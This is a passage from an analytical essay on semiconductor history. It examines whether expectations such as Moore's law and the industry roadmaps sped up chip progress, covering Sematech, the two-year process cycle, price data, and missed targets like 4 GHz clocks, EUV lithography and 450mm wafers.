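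Mollick argues that before the Japanese arrived, the Americans' problems would have delayed the whole 64K generation, because the few firms that were ready could not have supplied the market. With firms in several countries trying different approaches, they were less likely to all be late together. If, without Japanese competition, a generation due after three years had taken five, memory capacity would have doubled every 30 months over that period instead of every 18. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect of that competition, since the American firms would still have been competing with each other.

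Firms could race without believing in Moore's law, because each only had to expect that a rival would be on time. Mollick finds that the industry's pace was closely identified with the law only by the mid-1980s. Expectations may have mattered earlier, though, because a predictable trend can attract new competitors, who then help to keep it going. In 1974 the president of Japan's national telephone company judged that the country was three years behind the United States in advanced chips. Catching up was realistic partly because memory had become a standard product, made with stable processes, and its next generation was easy to foresee.

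### IBM's alternative to silicon

Expectations about silicon's future also affected funding for rival technologies. In the 1950s several companies began work on the cryotron, a computer switch made from superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Physics Today's *Between research and development* describes how General Electric and most of its competitors gave up on the cryotron in the early 1960s. One participant at General Electric said he could see the end of cryotrons once he understood silicon's potential to work in large arrays.

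IBM began a second attempt in 1964, using Josephson junctions, very fast switches made of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) argues that IBM pursued it because researchers expected silicon to fail, although it was improving quickly at the time. The paper calls this a "presumptive anomaly", a term the historian Edward Constant developed to explain why engineers turned to jet engines while propeller engines were still getting better.

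Heat was the expected problem with silicon. In 1980 Wilhelm Anacker of IBM estimated that a very fast mainframe built from the best semiconductor chips would give off about 20 kilowatts, too much to remove from such tightly packed circuits. A superconducting mainframe would give off less than 10 watts, and IBM expected it to be at least ten times as fast.

IBM ended the programme on 23 September 1983, after spending about $300 million by one account. Silicon had improved so quickly that Josephson devices were losing their advantage, and IBM was also having trouble designing a fast memory for the new computer. IBM had funded the programme while it expected silicon to reach a limit, and withdrew when that limit no longer seemed close enough to justify the cost.

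Belief in a trend can draw investment away from rival technologies in this way. Tech Monitor somewhat overstates the effect when it reports that IBM's exit almost halted superconducting research outside Japan. De Liso and colleagues describe Soviet groups that built what was then the world's fastest circuit in 1986, and IBM's own laboratories continued some work on superconductors. Still, when the largest investor leaves, it becomes harder to learn how good the alternative could have been.

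It is less clear that losing a rival made silicon improve faster. De Liso and colleagues suggest that IBM's superconducting computer programme may have spurred chipmakers on, because if it had succeeded they would have lost the world's largest computer maker as a customer. If so, its end relieved some of the pressure on them.

Japan kept funding superconducting computers after IBM withdrew. A MITI laboratory put nearly $135 million into a project with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, which provided matching funds, and work continued until 1990. They built a working superconducting microprocessor with 24,000 junctions, but silicon remained dominant. Cooling with liquid helium was expensive, and silicon chipmakers could pay for research out of rapidly growing sales, which superconducting computers did not have. The Japanese project suggests that IBM's withdrawal was not the only obstacle, though it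 cannot show what superconductors would have achieved with as much money as silicon had.

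## The semiconductor roadmaps and the change to a two-year cycle, 1992 to 2016

Until the late 1980s, chipmakers took their shared targets from Moore's law and the release dates of memory chips, without any formal agreement. In the 1990s they began to publish a joint schedule, and new process generations soon arrived every two years instead of every three. If a shared forecast has ever measurably sped up computing, this is the most likely case. But several other things changed in the industry at the same time.

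### Making the roadmap

Japan's success in memory chips pushed American firms into planning together. In 1987 and 1988, fourteen of them founded a research consortium called Sematech (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology). The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Only American companies could join, so Sematech turned away the Japanese firm NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that members argued at first about how to improve American manufacturing, and that the consortium increasingly worked on the machines and materials that chipmakers buy from suppliers.

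*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how the roadmap came out of this work. In April 1991 a federal committee brought together nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government. It asked them whether American firms could make chips with 120-nanometre features by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) They produced a plan called MicroTech 2000. People in the industry generally thought they could speed up but questioned whether it would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, took over the plan and assigned a committee under Gordon Moore to revise it.

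In November 1992, Moore's committee held a three-day workshop in Texas with about 170 experts by Lécuyer's count, or about 200 by Spencer and Seidel's. The participants planned five process generations over fifteen years. The organisers first drafted a table of overall targets by extending past trends. Features would shrink from 500 nanometres in 1992 to 100 in 2007, and the largest memory chips would grow from 16 million bits to 16 billion. Eleven working groups then worked out what each part of manufacturing would have to achieve to meet these targets.

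The resulting tables listed needs that suppliers could design for. For example, processing a square centimetre of silicon cost about $4.00 in 1992, and the target for 2007 was $3.50. The organisers allotted 35 per cent of this cost to lithography, the step that projects patterns onto the wafer. A toolmaker could see when chipmakers would want a new lithography machine, how fine its lines had to be and roughly what it could cost to run. Red cells in the tables marked problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, so researchers could see where the schedule was most likely to fail.

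Research funders followed the roadmap. Sematech adopted it as its strategic plan and organised its programmes around the same list of technologies, and the US government used it to help set priorities for chip research. The 1992 workshop concluded that investment was out of balance between factory technology and other areas such as chip design, testing and packaging. In 1993 Sematech's board ordered new work in those areas. Spencer and Seidel both worked for Sematech and had reason to stress the roadmap's influence, but the board's decision came the year after the workshop, which is good evidence that the roadmap changed plans in this case.

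Almost 300 people took part in a 1994 revision of the roadmap. They assumed that chip complexity would continue to quadruple every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but they couldn't agree on how progress would slow, so the organisers kept the old trend.

### Ahead of schedule

The dates proved too cautious. According to Lécuyer, leading firms announced in 1995 that they were ahead of schedule. The 250-nanometre generation arrived in 1997, a year before the date in the 1994 roadmap. The 1997 roadmap scheduled the next generation for only two years later, and firms met that date. The table compares the early plans with what happened.

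| Smallest feature | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap | Actual introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 120–130 nm | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 | 2001 |

By 2001 the industry was three years ahead of its 1994 roadmap and only about a year behind the MicroTech plan, which many in the industry had thought uneconomic ten years earlier.

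The number of transistors in a given area grows by 26 per cent a year if it doubles every three years, and by 41 per cent a year if it doubles every two. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps both forecast the slower rate, so a published forecast of faster growth cannot have started the acceleration.

However, Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that Sematech adopted a new strategy in 1992, when William Spencer took over as chief executive. It aimed to cut the time between generations in its members' factories from three years to two. Members therefore had some reason to expect a two-year cycle before the published roadmap included one.

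The date of the change affects how much the 1997 roadmap could have contributed to it. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, notes that the industry's roadmaps at first dated the two-year cycle from 1995, while editions after 2004 dated it from 1998. If 1998 is right, the change came just after the organisers published two-year targets, which is consistent with the targets having caused it. If 1995 is right, the roadmap recorded a change that had already begun. Flamm is persuaded by the economists Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, who put the turning point nearer the mid-1990s.

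After the 1997 edition the roadmap became international, with sponsors in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Sematech had already lost its government funding, by mutual agreement, and had begun to work with foreign firms. (Flamm was one of the American officials who devised the policy of opening it up.)

The 1999 international roadmap forecast that generations would become longer again. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) points out that firms nevertheless introduced the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, two years after the previous one. This is close to a natural experiment on the effect of a forecast, because the actual pace did not slow when the published pace did. If firms had simply done what the roadmap forecast, they would have slowed down in 1999 and never sped up after 1994. Any effect of the roadmap on the pace must have worked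 in some other way.

### Why the pace changed

Lécuyer argues that firms sped up because everyone knew the targets. Meeting a published date gave a firm no advantage, so leading firms aimed to beat it. When they did, the organisers brought the dates forward, and firms had to aim earlier still. On this view, a roadmap can raise the pace even when its forecasts are wrong.

Flamm gives a similar account of the years before the roadmap. He thinks Moore's law worked through the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism", with each company keeping to the schedule because it expected its competitors to. The companies might have made more money at another pace if they had all kept to it.

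He sees Sematech's plan as an attempt to change this norm, and he describes two ways it could have worked. The organisers may have helped by finding gaps in the technology and getting research done on them in time. Or announcing new dates may have been enough, because it gave suppliers a credible reason to believe that the cycle was about to speed up, and they prepared for it. He thinks it may be impossible to determine how much each contributed. Only the second is purely an effect of belief. If nobody is working on a material that every factory will need, paying someone to develop it will help regardless of the date people expect.

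Spencer's own explanation suggests that the industry had some choice. In a talk printed in the National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (2002), he found no obvious reason why it had settled on two years instead of three, beyond a sense that a group of companies had discussed it and decided that it was possible and therefore desirable. But the companies must have had grounds for thinking it possible, perhaps improvements in lithography.

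At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Economic Growth and Semiconductor Productivity*, Randall Isaac of IBM argued that lithography helped shorten the cycle. The industry was moving to deep ultraviolet light, whose shorter wavelength allows finer lines. The move proved easier than expected and coincided with several other improvements, including more sensitive wafer coatings and corrections to the patterns. Engineers had expected trouble combining all of these at once but had little.

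The finest line that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light, the light-gathering power of its lens and an empirical constant. According to Spencer, engineers had improved the constant by a factor of two since 1995, although nobody knew exactly what determined it. Each new generation makes lines about 30 per cent finer, so two generations roughly halve their width (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The improvement in the constant was therefore equivalent to about two generations of progress, even with the same light and lenses.

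People had not forecast this progress, so it is hard to credit the forecast with causing it. The roadmap may still have helped, since funders who followed it paid for work on the problems it identified. Isaac also thought the surge probably could not last, because the next wavelengths were already causing difficulties. Yet Flamm finds that generations arrived about every two years until 2014. An unexpectedly easy step in lithography could explain why the faster pace began, but not why it continued for more than a decade after Isaac expected it to end.

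Intel had a separate reason to hurry. After it left the memory business in 1985, its factories fell behind those of the leading memory makers. Flamm compares when Intel and the memory makers first used each generation. Intel was two years late in 1989, three in 1991 and one in 1995. It caught up in 1997 by introducing a generation every two years while the rest of the industry still took three.

Intel's two-year pace began before the 1992 roadmap and did not depend on an industry-wide forecast. A firm that is behind can also move faster than the leaders, because they have already shown which methods work. After 1997 Intel no longer had this advantage, but it kept the same pace. Managers and suppliers may have become used to that pace, or Intel may have feared that a rival would overtake it if it slowed.

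Rival Korean firms had also become major producers, and Taiwanese rivals were growing quickly. Flamm accepts in both of his earlier papers that this competition gave firms a good reason to introduce new technology sooner. Demand was also strong, with worldwide chip sales growing by more than 25 per cent in both 1993 and 1994, according to Spencer and Seidel. Firms therefore had more money for research and factories, and research effort was rising in any case.

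These explanations overlap. A firm that expects strong competition will pay for more research, and good lithography makes it more credible that rivals will be early. All of them would also lead to faster progress in the mid-1990s, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered most. Lécuyer's argument has the advantage of explaining why firms repeatedly beat dates they had helped set. But this could also have happened if the forecasts were cautious and the technology turned out to be easier than expected.

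### What chip prices can show

Even if the cause of the shorter cycle is uncertain, we can estimate how much it was worth, as Flamm does, with a simple formula. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a unit of silicon area multiplied by the area the transistor takes up. Each generation roughly halved that area. The cost of processing a unit of working silicon area stayed roughly constant over long periods, because larger wafers and fewer faulty chips made up for more expensive equipment. Each generation therefore roughly halved the cost of a transistor.

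If the cost halves with each generation, it falls by 21 per cent a year on a three-year cycle and 29 per cent a year on a two-year cycle. Memory designers saved another 30 per cent of the area in each generation by fitting the parts of a chip more tightly together. The cost then falls to about 35 per cent of its former level with each generation, or by 30 per cent a year on a three-year cycle and 41 per cent on a two-year cycle.

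Actual memory prices fell by roughly 30 per cent a year between 1974 and 1995, which matches the formula. Flamm acknowledges that the match is not surprising, because he had used memory chips to estimate the saving from tighter design. But he measured prices independently, by comparing the prices of the same chip models from one period to the next, so the match somewhat supports his account.

By this reckoning, the shorter cycle should have increased the yearly fall in memory prices by about 11 percentage points. The actual increase was much larger. Flamm's figures below show the yearly fall in price after adjusting for quality.

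| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Microprocessors | 40.4% | 61.9% |
| Thyristors and rectifiers | 0.8% | 12.9% |
| Power transistors | 0.8% | 10.3% |

From the end of 1995 to the end of 1998, memory prices fell by 64 per cent a year. Flamm concludes that much of the acceleration was temporary. He expected prices to fall by a little over 40 per cent a year in the long run, up from about 30 per cent. On his figures, the shorter cycle explains roughly 11 of the 30 or more percentage points added to the annual rate of decline. He attributes the rest to swings in demand, stronger competition, shorter product lives and some products moving to newer manufacturing processes.

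Memory prices help explain why the late 1990s are such a poor sample. Prices were nearly flat from 1992 to 1995, and memory makers earned large profits. By Spencer's account, the industry then had too much capacity, and prices collapsed. Part of the later fall therefore only made up for the earlier flat years.

Averaging over the whole period removes some of this effect. Between 1991 and 1999 memory prices fell by 34.5 per cent a year. Under Flamm's formula, costs would have fallen by about 36 per cent a year with a three-year cycle for the first four years and a two-year cycle for the next four, or by 30 per cent a year with a three-year cycle throughout. The actual figure is closer to 36 per cent, but one year of glut or shortage could account for the difference.

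Profit margins are a further complication, because a price can fall when a seller's costs fall or when the seller accepts less profit. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, used data on Intel's operations and found that its markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. Competition can shrink markups without any change in the technology. Margins swung even more widely in memory chips, where prices depend heavily on whether the world has too many factories or too few. But costs per transistor did fall faster in memory chips from the middle of the decade, so narrower margins do not fully explain the fall in memory prices.

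Another reason for caution is that the prices of thyristors, rectifiers and power transistors, in the lower rows of the price table, also began to fall 10 to 12 percentage points faster after 1995. These simple parts control or convert electric current, and makers generally don't need the newest process generation to produce them, so something other than the two-year cycle must have been lowering prices across the industry. If it also made microprocessor prices fall 10 points faster, the two-year cycle could account for only about half of the acceleration in their decline. The comparison is rough, because the markets for these products differ in many ways.

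After 2001, prices fell more slowly again, although new generations still arrived every two years. The decline in chip prices can therefore speed up or slow down for several years without a matching change in the technology.

None of this evidence shows why the cycle became shorter, so it cannot show how much expectations contributed. Flamm's formula starts from the length of a generation and calculates the effect on costs. It would give the same answer if firms had sped up because of the roadmap, because of Korean competition or because lithography was easy. The price data can support the view that technology advanced faster, and they limit how much of the fall in prices can be attributed to that advance.

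### Members and non-members of Sematech

A more direct test would compare firms that took part in joint planning with firms that did not. Irwin and Klenow made such a comparison in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, using financial data on US semiconductor firms to test whether joining Sematech changed a firm's research spending, profits, investment or productivity.

They tested two ideas about what the consortium did. The first was that it raised members' research spending by committing them to research that also benefits other firms, which each firm alone would tend to neglect. The second was that it lowered their spending by letting them share results instead of each paying for the same work.

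Flamm and Wang report that the data covered 1971 to 1993 and that members spent slightly less on research, as a share of sales, than they otherwise would have. The effect was only marginally statistically significant. Irwin and Klenow took it as evidence that members were avoiding duplication.

Flamm and Wang object that lower spending could have another cause. In economic models of joint research, firms that set their budgets together spend more when each firm's research helps the others a great deal, because they count the benefits to one another. When it helps the others very little, they may spend less. A fall in spending therefore doesn't show that members were sharing results.

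The study is also limited as evidence on whether expectations sped up progress. Its data end in 1993, only a year after Sematech adopted the two-year goal and before the pace changed, and it measures spending rather than speed. Members could have moved faster while spending less if they avoided duplicating work, or spent more without moving faster if they were racing.

Newer data would remove the first of these limits but not a more basic one. Comparing members with non-members can detect what firms gained from membership, but not the benefit of shared target dates, which was available to any firm that knew them. The industry association gave the 1992 roadmap away free around the world, so non-members could plan by its targets and buy machines that suppliers had developed to meet them. If the roadmap sped up every firm equally, the comparison would find no effect.

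Some evidence suggests that benefits spread to non-members. Flamm and Wang describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Some non-members' shares appeared to gain a little. However, share prices reflect only what investors expected the results to be worth, and Horrigan studied individual announcements, not the roadmap.

### Who gained, and why the roadmap ended

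The same study gives a clue to who gained from faster progress. Sematech's announcements clearly raised the share prices of members that made both chips and computer systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on those of firms that mainly sold chips, including Intel and Texas Instruments. One possible reason is that competition forces chipmakers to pass lower costs on to their customers, while a firm that uses its own chips can keep more of the benefit. Buyers of computers certainly gained from cheaper chips, and by Lécuyer's account Intel also gained in the long run.

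Spencer said that the change put great pressure on toolmakers, because they now had to produce a new generation of equipment every two years. They also had less time to earn back the cost of developing each generation before the next one replaced it.

Writing in 2009, Flamm reports repeated calls from within the industry to lengthen the cycle and so improve profits, none of which had succeeded. No firm could safely slow down alone, because its rivals might keep going. Firms' expectations about one another may have kept the pace faster than was most profitable for them as a group. Such expectations can sustain a pace only while firms are able to meet it.

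The two-year cycle ended with the 14-nanometre generation in 2014, according to Flamm. Intel, which had advertised its regular schedule since 2007, acknowledged in its annual report for 2016 that the cycle had ended. By early 2018 it expected a gap of close to four years between the 14-nanometre generation and the next, because of problems in the manufacturing process itself.

Shared planning was weakening too. Intel and others reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012, and its organisers ended it in 2016. By then few firms could afford to build factories for the newest generation. Those that remained could agree dates directly with a few suppliers, and they had less to gain from a public schedule that their rivals could also read. The pace had slowed before the roadmap ended, so its end cannot have caused the slowdown. The earlier departures might have contributed, but firms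 may also have left because they no longer expected a common schedule to hold.

The roadmap's successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which the engineers' association IEEE took on in 2016. It starts from what computer systems and their users will need, for example in data centres and mobile devices, and works back to the chips and other parts required. It still looks about fifteen years ahead and identifies unsolved problems, but it no longer treats smaller transistors as the main route to better computers.

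## Hardware roadmaps that missed their targets

Chipmakers reached the targets of their 1990s roadmaps early. Later forecasts were often too optimistic, even though the same companies believed them and sometimes spent billions trying to meet them. A missed target can show how much belief in a forecast helps bring it about, but only if we know whether physics, engineering, cost or a lack of agreement caused the miss.

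### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. When Intel announced its manufacturing plans in December 2000 (Shimpi, 2000, *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes*), its Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz. Intel forecast that its processors in 2005 would have 400 million transistors and run at 10 GHz on less than one volt (AnandTech, *Facts from Intel*).

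The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap also forecast that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

These forecasts followed several years in which engineers had done better than expected. A transistor's gate turns its current on and off, and a shorter gate switches faster. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that the most advanced designs had gates 90 nanometres long, whereas the roadmap of two years earlier had forecast 140 at best. Intel had also run part of a processor at 10 GHz in its laboratory. In a Pentium 4, that part already ran at twice the speed of the whole chip, so the result pointed to a processor of only 5 GHz.

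Clock speeds had risen for decades without overheating the chips because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by 30 per cent, they can raise the clock speed by about 40 per cent without increasing the heat from each square millimetre of chip. If they make the same changes but leave the voltage alone, the heat per square millimetre doubles.

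| Change per generation | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.48 | × 0.98 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | about × 1 | × 2 |

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor switching quickly. But some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through a transistor that is off, and their number grows exponentially as the threshold falls, roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt. Better design can reduce this leakage, but at a given temperature physics sets a minimum for ordinary transistors. The insulation under the gate had also become so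 thin that current leaked through it.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, a processor it had meant to launch at 7 GHz or more. That month the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" with its 90-nanometre chips. According to TechSpot, an early Tejas sample was rated at 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, compared with 84 watts for an existing Pentium 4 at the same speed. If power had risen in proportion to clock speed, Tejas would have needed 375 watts at 7 GHz.

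In October 2004 Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium, *Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004) reported. Its fastest processor then ran at 3.6 GHz. More than twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

Clock speeds stopped rising, but the same firms, using the same factories and suppliers, went on doubling the number of transistors per unit of area about every two years until 2014. Lost confidence or a shortage of money therefore do not explain the stall well. In the growth model, the industry had reached *L*, the technical limit, for clock speed but not for density. Intel had strong commercial reasons to keep raising clock speed, since it was the company's preferred measure of performance and some government buyers specified it in their contracts.

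The wider expectation that computers would keep getting faster persisted. Nine days after the reports about the 4 GHz Pentium, an Intel engineer's talk, *Gigascale Integration* (Borkar, 2004), still set a goal of a trillion instructions per second by 2010. Intel moved its effort to larger on-chip memories and chips containing several processors. This was only a partial substitute because, as *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) points out, many computing problems cannot be fully divided among processors working at the same time.

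### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

In December 2000, Intel also expected its lithography for the 70-nanometre generation, due in 2005, to use two new kinds of light, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print much finer lines than the 193-nanometre light that chipmakers were then starting to use.

Neither 157-nanometre light nor extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light was ready for Intel's 2005 generation of chips, so Intel made them with 193-nanometre light. The industry soon gave up on 157 nanometres because engineers found they could get finer lines from 193-nanometre light by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers did not use EUV in volume until about 2019, fourteen years after Intel's target date.

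Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is hard to work with because almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors, each of which absorbs about a third of what reaches it. The light comes from droplets of molten tin, which a laser hits tens of thousands of times a second. For years the source was too dim, which meant that each wafer took longer to expose and an expensive machine would produce too few chips to pay for itself. In late 2013 the Dutch firm ASML, which was developing the machines, could reliably produce 55 watts. Chipmakers wanted 80 watts to begin development work and needed about 250 for mass production.

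By 2012 EUV was already seven years late, but its future customers agreed to pay for more research. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC promised ASML €1.38 billion over five years to speed up the development of EUV and of machines for larger wafers. ASML also sold them 23 per cent of its shares for €3.85 billion, but it returned that money to its other shareholders instead of spending it on research. Intel also placed advance orders for both kinds of machine, according to Semiconductor Digest. Advance orders remove some of the risk that the toolmaker faced in the two-firm game.

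Chipmakers had good reasons to keep funding EUV. Without it, they had to print the finest layers in several steps with the older light, and each extra step added cost and another chance of misalignment, so EUV became more valuable while they waited for it. They could also track progress by a single number, the power of the EUV light source, which kept increasing. The main obstacles were engineering problems, which research money could help solve.

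EUV lithography is probably the best example in this section of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted, though much later than planned. If ASML's customers had stopped believing in it in 2012, the machines would probably have arrived even later. But we know their belief was justified only because the machines eventually worked. IBM also supported superconducting computers for nearly two decades, and those never reached the market.

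### The move to 450-millimetre wafers

The second project that ASML's customers paid for was meant to make chips cheaper by using larger wafers. Chipmakers had moved from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300 millimetres around 2001. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for 450 millimetres, which would give 2.25 times the area. *Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition* (2008) records that they wanted a pilot line by 2012. They chose that date partly by extrapolating from earlier transitions, which had come about ten years apart.

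The dispute over moving to larger wafers was about who would pay for it. George (2009), in *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply*, saw no significant technological barrier to making the new tools, although even a simple change of scale could use a lot of resources.

Sematech's manufacturing arm estimated that a 450-millimetre tool would cost 1.3 times as much as its predecessor and produce 2.3 times as many chips. Spending on tools per chip would fall to 1.3/2.3, or about 57 per cent, of its former level. Including materials, labour and maintenance, the cost of processing each chip would fall by about a third. This was attractive to chipmakers, but their savings on tools would be lost revenue for toolmakers. To keep toolmakers' sales level, a price cut of at most a third would have to raise demand for chips about 77 per cent above what it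 would otherwise have been. Toolmakers would also have to recover their development costs.

In 1995 the semiconductor industry agreed to start using 300-millimetre wafers in 1998. Toolmakers paid to develop the machines, while chipmakers paid only to test them. The lithography machines were not ready in time, so nobody could equip a complete factory, and then the Asian financial crisis led chipmakers to postpone their orders. By the time they wanted the tools, the first versions were out of date and toolmakers had to redesign them. George cites an estimate that development cost $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for the 200-millimetre tools. Suppliers that had relied on the agreed date did worse than those that had waited.

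George compares the toolmakers' position in 2009 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would earn more as a group if they all refused to develop 450-millimetre machines, but each could take customers from its rivals by developing them alone. The comparison fits direct competitors well, but it fits less well between a maker of furnaces and a maker of lithography machines, for example, because neither can sell anything until the other is ready. George acknowledges this, noting that suppliers would lose their investment if too few others joined them.

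A shared date is easy to miss when a factory needs a complete set of tools. Suppose it needs ten kinds of machine from ten suppliers, and each supplier has a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten will be ready. So even a supplier that is confident about its own work may have good reason to wait.

Large chipmakers tried to overcome this by paying part of the cost. Intel gave the larger wafers priority, promising ASML €553 million for 450-millimetre tools and €276 million for EUV, according to its announcement, reproduced by TechPowerUp. Intel, TSMC, Samsung, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed a consortium in Albany, New York, which committed about $825 million over five years, although Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* reports that suppliers provided a little more than half of this.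 New York State pledged another $200 million. By the end of 2013 the consortium had 41 tools in Albany or at its partners' sites. *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014) reported that the consortium planned to be ready for volume production in 2018 or 2019.

But TSMC had already changed its mind, for reasons that Shang-Yi Chiang, its head of research at the time, gives in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). He describes larger wafers as a way for big firms to drive out small ones, since toolmakers stop offering their newest machines for the old size. TSMC had gained from this with 300-millimetre wafers, when its main competitors were smaller. By 2013 its only remaining competitors at the leading edge were Intel and Samsung, both larger than TSMC.

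Chiang had 6,000 research engineers and guessed that Intel had 8,000. If the new wafers occupied 3,000 engineers at each firm, he would have 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000. He took this argument to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who had recently presented investors with a 450-millimetre roadmap. Chiang then visited the big American toolmakers and found them all opposed. Chang agreed to withdraw from the project, but he worried that TSMC would seem uninterested in the future, so the company announced that its priority was advanced technology.

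The 450mm project ended more slowly than Chiang's account suggests. He says it ended in July 2013, when he told Intel and Samsung his company's priority at a private meeting and Intel announced the same priority the next day. ASML paused its 450mm work late that year until customers' demand and timing were clear, an ASML spokesperson said in Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Happened To 450mm?* describes a period when all the major toolmakers and foundries had stepped back to reassess and only Intel had not. SemiWiki dates Intel's own retreat to 2014, when it reportedly had underused factories and an empty shell for a new one. The consortium closed at the end of 2016, according to McGrath (2017), in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*.

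The transition may have failed because it wasn't worth its cost, rather than because companies failed to coordinate. If larger wafers had saved enough money, chipmakers could have fully compensated toolmakers and still come out ahead. The savings were smallest in lithography, because a machine exposes a wafer one small area at a time, so a larger wafer takes longer. ASML told Chiang that it could save nothing there. Toolmakers also needed a long time to earn back their investment. A 1997 Sematech study cited by Cadence found that a wafer size stays in production for about 24 years. To justify 450-millimetre tools, a supplier would have had to count on demand for them until 2040 or later, and nobody knew how chips would be made by then.

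Comparing ASML's EUV and 450-millimetre wafer projects helps show how much depended on agreement between companies. The same three customers supported both projects in 2012, and Intel put twice as much money into the wafers as into EUV. A chipmaker could install a single EUV machine in an existing factory and benefit from it whatever its competitors did, but a 450-millimetre machine was useless until all the other machines on the production line could handle wafers of that size. The projects also differed in their expected savings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement. Still, it suggests that money and a public target are not enough if one important participant can gain by leaving.

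### Intel's 10-nanometre process

While the wafer project was failing, Intel was falling behind schedule. SemiAccurate's *ASML stops 450mm dead* (2013) projected a new Intel generation every two years, with 14 nanometres in 2014, 10 nanometres in 2016 and 7 nanometres in 2018. Intel shipped a few 10-nanometre processors in 2018 but did not sell them in large numbers until 2019.

The names of these generations no longer matched any particular measurement on the chip, so they are a poor guide to which company was ahead. Chiang says the dimensions of TSMC's 10-nanometre process were closer to those of Intel's 14-nanometre process. In 2018 TSMC was producing chips in volume on its 7-nanometre process, which was roughly as dense as Intel's 10-nanometre process. TSMC, which had been behind Intel for years, therefore reached about that density first.

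TSMC succeeded in making chips of this density, so physics did not prevent it. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so the late arrival of EUV cannot fully explain Intel's delay. The lack of EUV made the work harder for both companies, because they had to build up the finest layers in several steps.

Intel had chosen a more difficult target. It aimed to multiply density by 2.7 in one generation, instead of the normal doubling, while introducing new materials. In 2017 it presented this larger step as a way to stay on trend even though its generations were taking longer. To match a doubling every two years, the step had to take a little under three years. It took about five, so density doubled only about every three and a half years. If Intel set the larger target to keep up with Moore's law, the expectation of steady growth contributed to the delay.

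Chiang gives a similar explanation from a competitor's point of view. He says Intel took a risk on something new in every generation, while TSMC usually waited a generation before adopting Intel's innovations. He thinks TSMC did nothing special but avoided major mistakes. He left his post at TSMC in 2013, so he did not see either company's work on these processes firsthand.

Intel paid for its own process and bore most of the loss. Customers could see TSMC and Samsung still advancing, so the rest of the industry did not take Intel's delay as a sign that progress was over. Intel's rival AMD, which designs processors but doesn't manufacture them, moved its main products to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. When several firms pursue the same target, one firm's failure may only change which one reaches it.

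### Hard-disk density

The whole hard disk industry fell short of a forecast for 2020 that Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim published in 2009. They calculated that if storage density kept growing by about 40 per cent a year, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40. They judged thirteen other memory technologies against this forecast and doubted that any would match hard disks on cost. Anyone who accepted the forecast had a reason not to invest in the alternatives.

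A typical drive of this kind held half a terabyte in 2009 and about 2 terabytes by 2020, a seventh of the forecast. Capacity grew by about 13 per cent a year over that period.

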